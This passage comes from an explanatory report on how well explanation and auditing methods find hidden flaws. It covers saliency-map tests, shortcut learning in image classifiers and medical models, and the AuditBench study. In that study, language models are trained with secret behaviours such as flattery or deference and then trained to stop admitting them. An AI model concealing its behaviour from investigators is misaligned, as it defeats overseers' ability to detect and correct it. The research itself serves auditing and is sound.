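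Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticized the randomization test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They proved that a common measure of similarity between maps favors noisy maps. A method that returned random dots every time would get an excellent score, because its maps would never resemble each other. They also pointed out that the lower layers keep their learned weights for most of the procedure. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, changing the higher layers can't make it affect the answer, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When they covered parts of images to see which ones affected the answer, guided backpropagation identified those parts better than the gradient methods that had beaten it in the randomization test.

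The result of a sanity check also depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these images because it highlighted the right object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one.

These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by this test. They don't justify relying on a guided backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph with one object, which can look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Researchers still use the test in 2026, with some changes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass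 them and still be useless for a particular job.

### Shortcuts that the examiner does not suspect

The best-known successes of explanation methods involve shortcuts. In 2016, for example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether such methods also help an examiner who does not know what to look for.

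The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three signals to the images in a single class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They counted a network as flawed if, when they added the signal to images it had placed in other classes, it reassigned more than 85% of them to the chosen class. For a network to count as clean, that figure had to stay below 10% for all three signals.

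When an image contained the tag, heat maps of a flawed network marked it, but heat maps of clean networks often marked it too. The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. Two unrelated images score close to 0, and scores above 0.75 are high.

| Images | Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
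| Hand X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dogs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored it. An examiner who sees a highlighted tag therefore has a reason to investigate, but can't yet conclude that the network uses it.

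The examiner also needs an image that contains the tag, since a heat map can't highlight something that isn't there. On images without the tag, Adebayo and colleagues found nothing in the maps that revealed the problem. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it, because it had no outline to highlight.

They also tested TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a network's output responds to a concept the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but only when the user thought to test for those concepts. It missed the blur. In a study with 200 people, participants who had no hint about the shortcut did not clearly reject the flawed network with any of the methods.

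Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that these scores are hard to interpret. To show this, they made a fake method whose heat maps were pure noise. It scored 0.965 on the test for known signals, where a perfect method scores 1.

Their own approach replaces the human examiner with a second network. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 clean networks to recognise simple shapes. The second network learned from the explanations of 70 of each kind, then judged explanations from the remaining 60. It was right at least 98% of the time using heat maps on one set of images, and 72–83% of the time on another. It often succeeded when the images didn't contain the signal and the maps looked normal to people.

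So the maps contain more evidence than a person can see. But this only partly answers the objection about unknown shortcuts, because the second network had been trained on 70 networks with exactly the same flaw. A hospital usually has one classifier and no labelled collection of flawed copies. Kaneko's defence against poisoning had a similar limitation, since it worked well once somebody supplied examples of the trigger.

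### Pooling explanations and editing inputs

Several newer methods don't rely on a person inspecting heat maps one at a time. SpRAy, from 2019, sorts the heat maps for a whole dataset into clusters. If most maps for "horse" highlight the animal but one cluster highlights a copyright notice in the corner, the examiner can see that the network has two ways of recognising horses.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested this under hard conditions. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images, and in the harder versions a shortcut agreed with the right answer 98% of the time. In the simplest case, a network had to classify a small square as dark or bright, and the background brightness was the shortcut. The network correctly classified 97.5% of validation images, which contained the same shortcut, but only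 51.1% of test images in which the background brightness was unrelated to the answer.

SpRAy found 19 of the 20 images in which the background pointed to the wrong answer, with two false alarms. It did much worse on photographs of faces, where the shortcut was how strongly a watermark showed. Of the 30 unsmiling faces it picked out as having a strong watermark, only six did. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, it gave no usable result. Even the successes took a lot of manual work, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups and Delzer and Bender had to try many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have repeated the successes.

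Another approach is to use counterfactual explanations, which are edited images that stay as close as possible to the original but that the network classifies differently. Suppose the network changes its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" when an image generator makes the watermark bolder. The person in the image still isn't smiling, so the network must be using something other than the smile. Someone checking the network needs to know what a smile looks like but doesn't need to suspect the watermark beforehand, which is a major advantage over TCAV.

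Delzer and Bender used such images to correct the networks. A second network, trained on balanced data, stood in for a human expert and labelled each edited image. The original network was then trained further on the images where the two disagreed. Accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut, rose from 51.1% to 94.5% for the squares and from 76.2% to 87.2% in one version of the hair task. This method came first in six of nine comparisons, though it brought no improvement in one experiment with tissue images. The results may be somewhat optimistic, because Bender helped to develop the method and the labels did not come from a human expert.

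Testing classifiers on edited images can also reveal a flaw that ordinary accuracy hides. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes classifiers trained to detect fluid around the lungs. Their training data linked the disease, at ten strengths, to the view from which the X-ray was taken. A generator then redrew each test X-ray from another view. As the link got stronger, the classifiers' ability to rank the redrawn X-rays fell towards chance, while their results on the originals declined more slowly. However, the testers chose in advance to change the view.

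Text and sound need different tools. *UNMASK* (2026) checks candidate cues in text by looking at examples where the cue points to the wrong answer. If a classifier labels 30% of negative film reviews that mention an Oscar as positive, but only 5% of negative reviews that don't, it probably relies on the word. The method then edits texts to confirm that the cue causes the errors. For sound, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) extracts the clips that best explain a classifier's decisions. Other AI models describe these clips and list the recurring concepts, and a person reviews the list. If "traffic noise" recurs for the class "dog", the reviewer learns of a possible shortcut without having suspected traffic beforehand.

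Some methods search inside the network for directions that correspond to concepts. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses the network's own mistakes to find which of these directions are suspicious. A network that relies on snow to recognise wolves will miss wolves on grass and mistake huskies in snow for wolves. A small adjustment towards the right answers would increase the activity of the snow concept in the first case and reduce it in the second. The changes to real wolf features would differ less between the two cases. The method needs correct labels for the animals but not for the snow.

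Newer methods aren't always better, however. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests whether methods that explain a network's answers in terms of concepts assign less importance to the real concepts as the network relies more on a planted shortcut. For one method, on photographs of faces, the correlation was strong but had the wrong sign (−0.84). When the network relied entirely on the shortcut, the importance assigned to the real concepts rose sharply.

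### Whether a good explanation can be wrong

Rudin has a more basic objection to post hoc explanations, which would hold however much the methods improved. An explanation that agreed with the model on every input would compute the same thing as the model, so people could use the explanation and discard the model. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong. One that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in about one case in ten, and the reader generally doesn't know whether her case is one of those.

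The first half of the argument is right about what an explanation computes, but a perfect explanation could still be far easier to read than the network. The first block-sorting network, for instance, computes exactly 1 − |x₁ − x₂|. Rudin could reply that this supports her case, since the formula would then be better to use than the network, but nobody has such a formula for large networks.

Agreement is also a weaker test than it seems. In the postcode example, "score by postcode" and "score by ethnicity" give the same result for every applicant, but they would give different results for someone who moved house. In the census experiment, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* compares explanations before and after a change in how the data represent one numerical feature. LIME's weights changed, although its weighted sum fitted the model about equally well each time.

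The best reply to Rudin is that an examiner looking for flaws doesn't need a complete account of how the network works. If a heat map highlights a hospital tag, an engineer can erase the tag and run the network again, much as the complaints board edited the eyebrows in Eric's photograph. If the diagnosis changes, the network relied on the tag in that case, and it no longer matters whether the heat map was faithful. If the diagnosis stays the same, the false lead took a few minutes to rule out.

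This reply doesn't help somebody who wants to show that a network has no flaw. An explanation that leaves out most of the computation may also leave out the shortcut, and somebody can deliberately build a biased model whose explanations look harmless. A clean heat map is therefore poor evidence that a classifier is safe. The reply also doesn't help a rejected loan applicant who wants the actual reason for the decision and can't run the network again. Rudin's objection seems correct in both cases.

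### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planted flaws are usually easier to find than natural ones. Testers make them strong, so that the network is certain to use them, and often put them in one place, where a heat map can mark them. Strength affects how well a method picks out the flaw. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a method that traces a network's errors back to pixels in the training images. In one experiment, some training pictures of dogs had a coloured patch. The more dogs had the patch, the more of the highlighted pixels lay inside it.

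Natural shortcuts can be weaker and harder to separate from the real evidence. One of Delzer and Bender's datasets, a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, contains such a shortcut. The network should decide whether a follicle is growing by its layers of cells, but growing follicles are usually also larger, so size can act as a shortcut. A heat map cannot mark size separately from the follicle itself, and many follicles are close to the border between small and large. Only 63% of the 145 growing follicles that SpRAy sorted as small were actually small.

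A method that misses an obvious planted signal will probably miss subtler natural ones, but finding a planted tag is only weak evidence that it would find a shortcut like size. Explanation methods have found real flaws that nobody planted, such as reliance on the snow behind the wolves. But nobody knows how many other flaws those networks had, so these cases can't provide a detection rate. Testers can calculate one from planted flaws because they know which flaws a method missed.

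Even in controlled tests, the testers know only about the flaws they planted. In one of Delzer and Bender's experiments with tissue images, the planted shortcut was a colour cast that differed between two hospitals. SpRAy instead grouped some images by a black bar across the picture that nobody had planted and that happened to appear only in images of healthy tissue. Delzer and Bender could not score this as a success because they had labels only for the colour cast, but a hospital would have wanted to know about the bar.

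## Blind audits: whether investigators find behaviour hidden in language models

The tests of heat maps mostly used image classifiers, which choose their answers from a short fixed list. A language model can write anything, so nobody can list all its possible flaws beforehand. It might flatter its users, or argue for one country's interests whenever a conversation turns to foreign policy.

Researchers use auditing games to test whether investigators can find behaviour hidden in a model. One side trains a model to have a secret behaviour. The other side receives the model, knows that it hides something, and has to work out what. This differs from the cryptographers' guessing game, in which the examiner only had to say whether somebody had tampered with the network.

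In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for blind audits and had an AI agent investigate them. Earlier studies had produced only a handful of models, too few to tell whether a tool works in general or only on one flaw.

### Planting a behaviour and training away the confessions

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Each is trained to play "PRISM-4", an assistant from a fictitious company, with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, affect many ordinary answers, while others, such as opposition to AI regulation, may appear only when the subject comes up.

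The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, another model acted out the behaviour in 3,000 conversations, and the researchers trained Llama on these and 3,000 ordinary ones so that it would still behave normally most of the time. In the second, they trained Llama on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. If enough of these documents describe PRISM-4 as a flatterer, a model instructed to be PRISM-4 starts to flatter people.

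Models trained in either way often admitted the behaviour when asked, which made them poor test cases for hidden flaws. So the researchers collected confessions with an automated set of probing questions and had a language model rewrite them to remove the revealing parts. They trained half of the models on the rewritten answers. They trained the other half with KTO, a method that also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and these models confessed less often. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gives the 56 models.

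Each model then went through 50 scenarios designed to provoke its behaviour, and a language model scored the answers. All 56 models still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, so failed training can't explain why an investigator finds nothing. This is also a good reason not to rely on asking a model about itself, since training made the models admit to their behaviour much less but left the behaviour in place.

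### Questioning the model

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, running as an agent that decides what to try next. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to name ten candidate behaviours. The investigation counts as a success if another language model judges that at least one of the ten matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of every model with every set of tools, for a total of 896 per set.

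In the basic version, the agent could only chat with the model and write the instructions that precede a conversation. Twelve other versions each added one tool.

Three of these tools change the form of the input. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. With user persona sampling, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model writes the user's next message instead of a reply. With text completion, the model continues raw text that isn't a conversation. The training against confessions applied to the model's replies as an assistant, so information missing from those replies may still appear when the model writes in another role.

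Each of the three also came in a "scaffolded" version, in which a separate model writes a varied batch of prompts, runs the target on them, and gives the agent all the prompts and outputs. The agent can supply a hint about what to look for.

The last black-box tool was Petri, an existing auditing program that turns short instructions into long test conversations. It ran 106 of these on each model, and the agent could read the 50 that Petri scored as most concerning or bizarre.

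### Reading the model's activations

The other five tools need white-box access because they use the model's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes a particular text. A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token.

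The logit lens takes the list of numbers a model has computed partway through the network and converts it into word scores, a step the model normally performs only after the last layer. The scores give a rough guess at which words the model is heading towards. In a model with a secret loyalty to a country, for instance, the country's name might score highly at an intermediate layer but not appear in the answer.

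Sparse autoencoders are more complicated, and explaining why they are used requires an example. Suppose the list had only two numbers and the model had to record three topics, with law as (1, 0), music as (−0.5, 0.87) and sport as (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a topic, a later layer multiplies the list by that topic's pair, adds the two products, and applies a ReLU. For a text about music, the check for music gives 1, while the checks for law and sport both give −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. So two numbers can record three topics. A text about law and music adds up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for those two topics both give 0.5, which is weaker but still correct. A text about all three topics adds up to (0, 0), and nothing can be recovered. The scheme works well as long as topics rarely occur together.

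This is called superposition, and it makes the individual numbers hard to read. The first number in the example is 1 for law and −0.5 for both music and sport, so it has no meaning by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the packing. It converts the activations x into a much longer list of features f, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the activations from those features. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

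|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part grows when the reconstruction is inaccurate. The second grows when many features are active, and λ sets the balance between the two. In the example, two numbers would go in and three features would come out, usually with only one active. Someone then has to label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

A probe estimates whether a property is present by measuring how far a model's activations point in a known direction. The same direction can also be added to the activations, as a steering vector, to change the output. Sheshadri and colleagues made one steering vector from the difference between activations for honest and dishonest answers, and another from the difference between activations for prompts that drew confessions and prompts that didn't. The agent saw the normal and steered answers side by side.

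The remaining tool, an activation oracle, is a model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in ordinary language.

### How often the investigator succeeded

The table shows success rates over all 56 models. Every version includes ordinary chat.

| Added tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, scaffolded | Black-box | 53.2% |
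| Prefilling, scaffolded | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The most effective tools don't require access to the model's weights. Of the white-box tools, activation oracles and the steering vector based on confessions did best, and each beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model. Steering the model towards honesty made the investigator perform worse.

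The method used to train the behaviour into the model affected success at least as much as the choice of tool. On models trained on documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of investigations after the milder training against confessions and in 82.6% after KTO. These models made up half of the total, so the tool's overall success rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. White-box tools also helped more on document-trained models. With the milder training, they raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9% but left it at about 34% on the others. On the harder models, tools that had helped elsewhere often lowered the success rate.

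A plausible explanation is that a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour can produce similar text when given a passage to complete. Few natural flaws would be described in training documents like these. A model that picks up an unwanted habit by imitating examples is probably more like the demonstration-trained models, so 31% seems a better estimate than 87% of this investigator's success rate on natural flaws.

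Success rates also varied widely between behaviours. The behaviour labelled "Animal Welfare" was identified in 60 of 64 investigations with plain chat and 37 with Petri's transcripts. For "Defer To Users", the figures were 17 and 41. Petri's standard instructions mostly describe dramatic situations with opportunities for sabotage, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the instructions were not designed to cover every kind of concerning behaviour. Even so, long conversations seem to bring out deference to the user better than single questions do.

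### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, using a quick test of whether a tool's output contained useful evidence about the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the agent's results in full investigations. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. At other times it couldn't tell evidence from noise, or it had good evidence but formed no hypothesis from it.

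The sparse autoencoder tool, for example, lists the 50 most active features at each token for 50 general questions. If each question is 20 tokens long, the list has 50,000 entries before any filtering, and a handful of them might concern the planted behaviour. Cardozo and colleagues found something similar with heat maps, which contained evidence that a trained network could use but people could not see.

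The poor results for sparse autoencoders show that Haiku 4.5 couldn't use the evidence in the activations within its budget, not that the evidence is missing. A stronger investigator may do much better. But the models under investigation will get stronger too, and a more capable model may hide its behaviour better than a Llama model trained to play a part.

Access still matters, even though the three best tools don't need the model's weights. They need control over the exact text that goes into the model, including the parts that mark who is speaking. An ordinary chat window doesn't provide this, so an outside examiner who has nothing else is in the position of the basic agent, which scored 35.5%.

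Varied prompts also reveal only behaviour that some reasonable prompt will provoke, so they won't expose a backdoor with a secret 64-bit trigger. The theorems on undetectable backdoors suggest that white-box access may not expose it either.

### The dispute over readable neurons

Sparse autoencoders are a workaround for neurons that lack clear roles, a problem that may be smaller than researchers believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI start-up Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that most neurons do have clear roles. If so, an examiner could study them directly, without training a second network that only approximates the first.

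Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view. Its most famous evidence was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this, with several seemingly unrelated roles, are called "polysemantic", and superposition was the leading explanation for them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

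The essay also reconsiders a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in the same network in 2019. The network seemed to store a car feature across a set of unrelated dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

The experiments with retrained networks are stronger evidence than these reinterpretations. Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had neurons for broader categories, such as a single neuron for cars where a larger network had several for different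 kinds of car. This counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run out of room, because the small versions should then have done so the most.

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Its neurons are the hidden units in its multilayer perceptrons, which alternate with its attention layers. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums, after passing one of them through a smooth function similar to ReLU. The result can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole" of the neuron. By this count, about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. Another 2–4% are not yet understood.

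In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools, newer models and a misunderstanding of how neurons develop. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well take it for an arbitrary mixture.

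Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends partly on how far down into a neuron's weak activations one looks and on the quality of the tool. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several. An automatic tool reported unrelated jobs for this neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata included the number mainly because early readers wanted one, and asks people to treat it as a rough indication.

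According to *Media Monitor*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports his objection that the claim uses the word "readable" too broadly. *Media Monitor* also reports two harsher reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a co-author of the work on backdoor defence described earlier, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

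Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be right because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles that somebody can briefly describe, while Hilton's is an estimate of how much of the model's workings people can explain. The two measures are nearly equivalent for the first block-sorting network, because it has only two hidden units and a one-line formula combines them. In a language model, somebody could have an accurate label for each of a million neurons and still be unable to say how they jointly produced an answer. Cammarata concedes that the findings are not a full solution and that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question.

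### Later evidence on neurons

Several studies in November tested parts of the claim. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, report that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. To test sparsity, they kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. In a Qwen model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%.

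That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) uses the same 2.9% allowance to measure 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest also has far more neurons, so it needs about twenty times as many. Anyone tracing a single prediction would therefore have about twenty times as many neurons to examine, which fits Søgaard's argument that size is what makes networks opaque.

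Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its role in the output is simple. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, so changing one neuron seldom made the model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved were generally related to the fact.

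Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors thinks a typical model packs extra features into its residual stream, roughly as in the example with three topics, but not into its neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and the residual stream has more need of compression. If this is right, Cammarata could be largely correct about neurons, but the numbers that pass between layers would still be hard to read without further tools.

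The case that single neurons are more readable than researchers thought in 2023 now looks fairly strong, at least for open models. Outsiders can't tell whether it holds for the models that companies keep private, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. It also isn't yet clear how readable neurons would affect an audit. One way to test this would be to give an investigator descriptions of the neurons in the AuditBench models and see whether its success rate rises above 58%.

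### Why a clean audit proves little

One clear example is enough to show that a model has a flaw. An investigator who suspects flattery can confirm it, or rule it out as a general habit, with a few dozen conversations. To show that a model hides nothing, an investigator must rule out behaviours that nobody has thought of. According to testingthewaters, this was one of the original reasons for studying the insides of networks.

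Readable neurons are of limited help in finding hidden behaviour, because people describe a neuron by observing it on some collection of text. If a trigger never occurs in that collection, nobody sees how the neuron responds to it. Even without a planted trigger, a neuron can have a rare second role. Tigges and colleagues discuss one that usually concerns Colorado and occasionally tornadoes. The automated description of the "John" neuron, which was based on when the neuron activates, doesn't mention John.

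An examiner also cannot dismiss the neurons that seem to make no difference. Suppose a model's average prediction error is 2 on the usual scale, and a planted behaviour affects one token in a million. If switching off some neurons destroyed that behaviour and raised the error on those tokens by 10, the average would rise by only 0.00001, or 0.0005%. That is thousands of times smaller than the 2.9% counted as negligible in the sparsity tests. The unexplained 2–4% is also a large number of poles. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, it would be 40,000 to 80,000.

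AuditBench measures how often an investigating agent finds a behaviour that exists. It doesn't measure false alarms in the same way, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent must always name ten candidates. The agent would presumably name ten for a harmless model too. False alarms are tolerable if someone then tests each candidate. Misses are more serious, because nobody will test for a behaviour the agent didn't name.

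A clean audit is more reassuring when the audit method misses fewer hidden behaviours. The best AuditBench tool finds roughly 87% of them in document-trained models and 31% in demonstration-trained models. Suppose one model in five has a hidden behaviour and an audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 20% to about 3% at the higher detection rate, but only to about 15% at the lower one. A company with a new model doesn't know which rate applies, because it doesn't know how a hidden behaviour would have got there.

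Repeating the audit helps only if later attempts can find behaviours that earlier ones missed. Ten independent attempts, each with a 31% chance of finding a behaviour, would all miss it about 2% of the time. But if the investigator always finds the same 31% of behaviours, the nine extra attempts find nothing new. Real audits probably fall between these two cases, and the contrast between plain chat and Petri suggests that changing the tools is better than running the same ones again.

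Examiners checking for discrimination have an advantage because they usually know which attribute to vary. For example, an employer that screens applications with a language model can submit each one twice, under names that suggest different groups. But if the model favours one group only when the job advertisement mentions frequent travel, testing 10,000 pairs of applications for office jobs whose advertisements don't mention it will not reveal the bias.

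## Medical systems examined in use

Researchers have found unintended flaws in medical models, including models that hospitals were already using. These cases help show whether people missed the flaws because the models were opaque or for some other reason, such as secrecy or a badly chosen target.

### Asthma as a sign of low risk

In the mid-1990s, a US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a single weighted sum into a probability. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who dies has a higher risk score than a randomly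 chosen patient who survives, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The project decided not to use the networks because a different model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. Using this pattern to decide whom to admit would mean sending home the patients who had survived because hospitals treated them aggressively.

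The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and the researchers knew several ways to correct it. Caruana and colleagues explain that they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers only needed to change one weight to correct it.

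Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, and a doctor can view each of these as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, close to what the networks had achieved on the same data. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because they too get earlier and more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* summarises a later talk in which Caruana said that the old networks had probably learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease as well. Nobody noticed at the time, because the rule-based model had no rules about either.

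Opacity was only part of the problem. Testing the networks on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the flaw, because those patients had received the same care. A readable model would also have passed that test, but a doctor could look through everything it had learned and spot what made no medical sense.

An examiner with black-box access could have come fairly close to this. Each record has 46 features, so rerunning every record with each feature changed in turn takes about 650,000 runs, which a modern computer can do in seconds. The results would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The examiner could still have missed patterns that depend on several features at once, and would have needed a doctor to recognise which results were dangerous.

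### Networks that recognised the hospital

This kind of search doesn't work for X-rays, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used X-rays from three US hospital systems to test whether networks that detect pneumonia work outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. One network trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

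Even the first figure was misleading. The AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. In the combined data, 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without considering the lungs, therefore gives an AUC of 0.861.

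A network can use this rule if it can recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

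To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers made five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients overall in every dataset, but the rate at each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
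| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals. As the difference between the rates grew, its results improved at the original hospitals and got worse in Indiana.

Researchers discovered this failure by testing the network on X-rays from a hospital that had supplied no training data, which did not require reading the network's weights. Earlier studies had usually tested such networks on images from the same source as the training data. Opacity did make the cause harder to find. Zech and colleagues note that their network had almost seven million parameters and that methods for identifying which features drive its predictions are inexact. People can also miss visible clues. The researchers noticed only when they went through the images by hand that Mount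 Sinai's emergency department used a different brand of scanner from its wards and stored the images with black and white reversed.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The groups took their images of infected patients from one source and their other images from a different one, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way, using 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 X-rays from NIH. On X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

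Explanation methods were more useful here than in the pneumonia study. Heat maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained an image generator to make X-rays of uninfected patients look like those of infected ones. The generator changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often changed the side markers and image edges too.

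DeGrave and colleagues then edited the X-rays to check these clues. Swapping the side markers between infected and uninfected patients changed the networks' predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, imitating a difference in patient positioning, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

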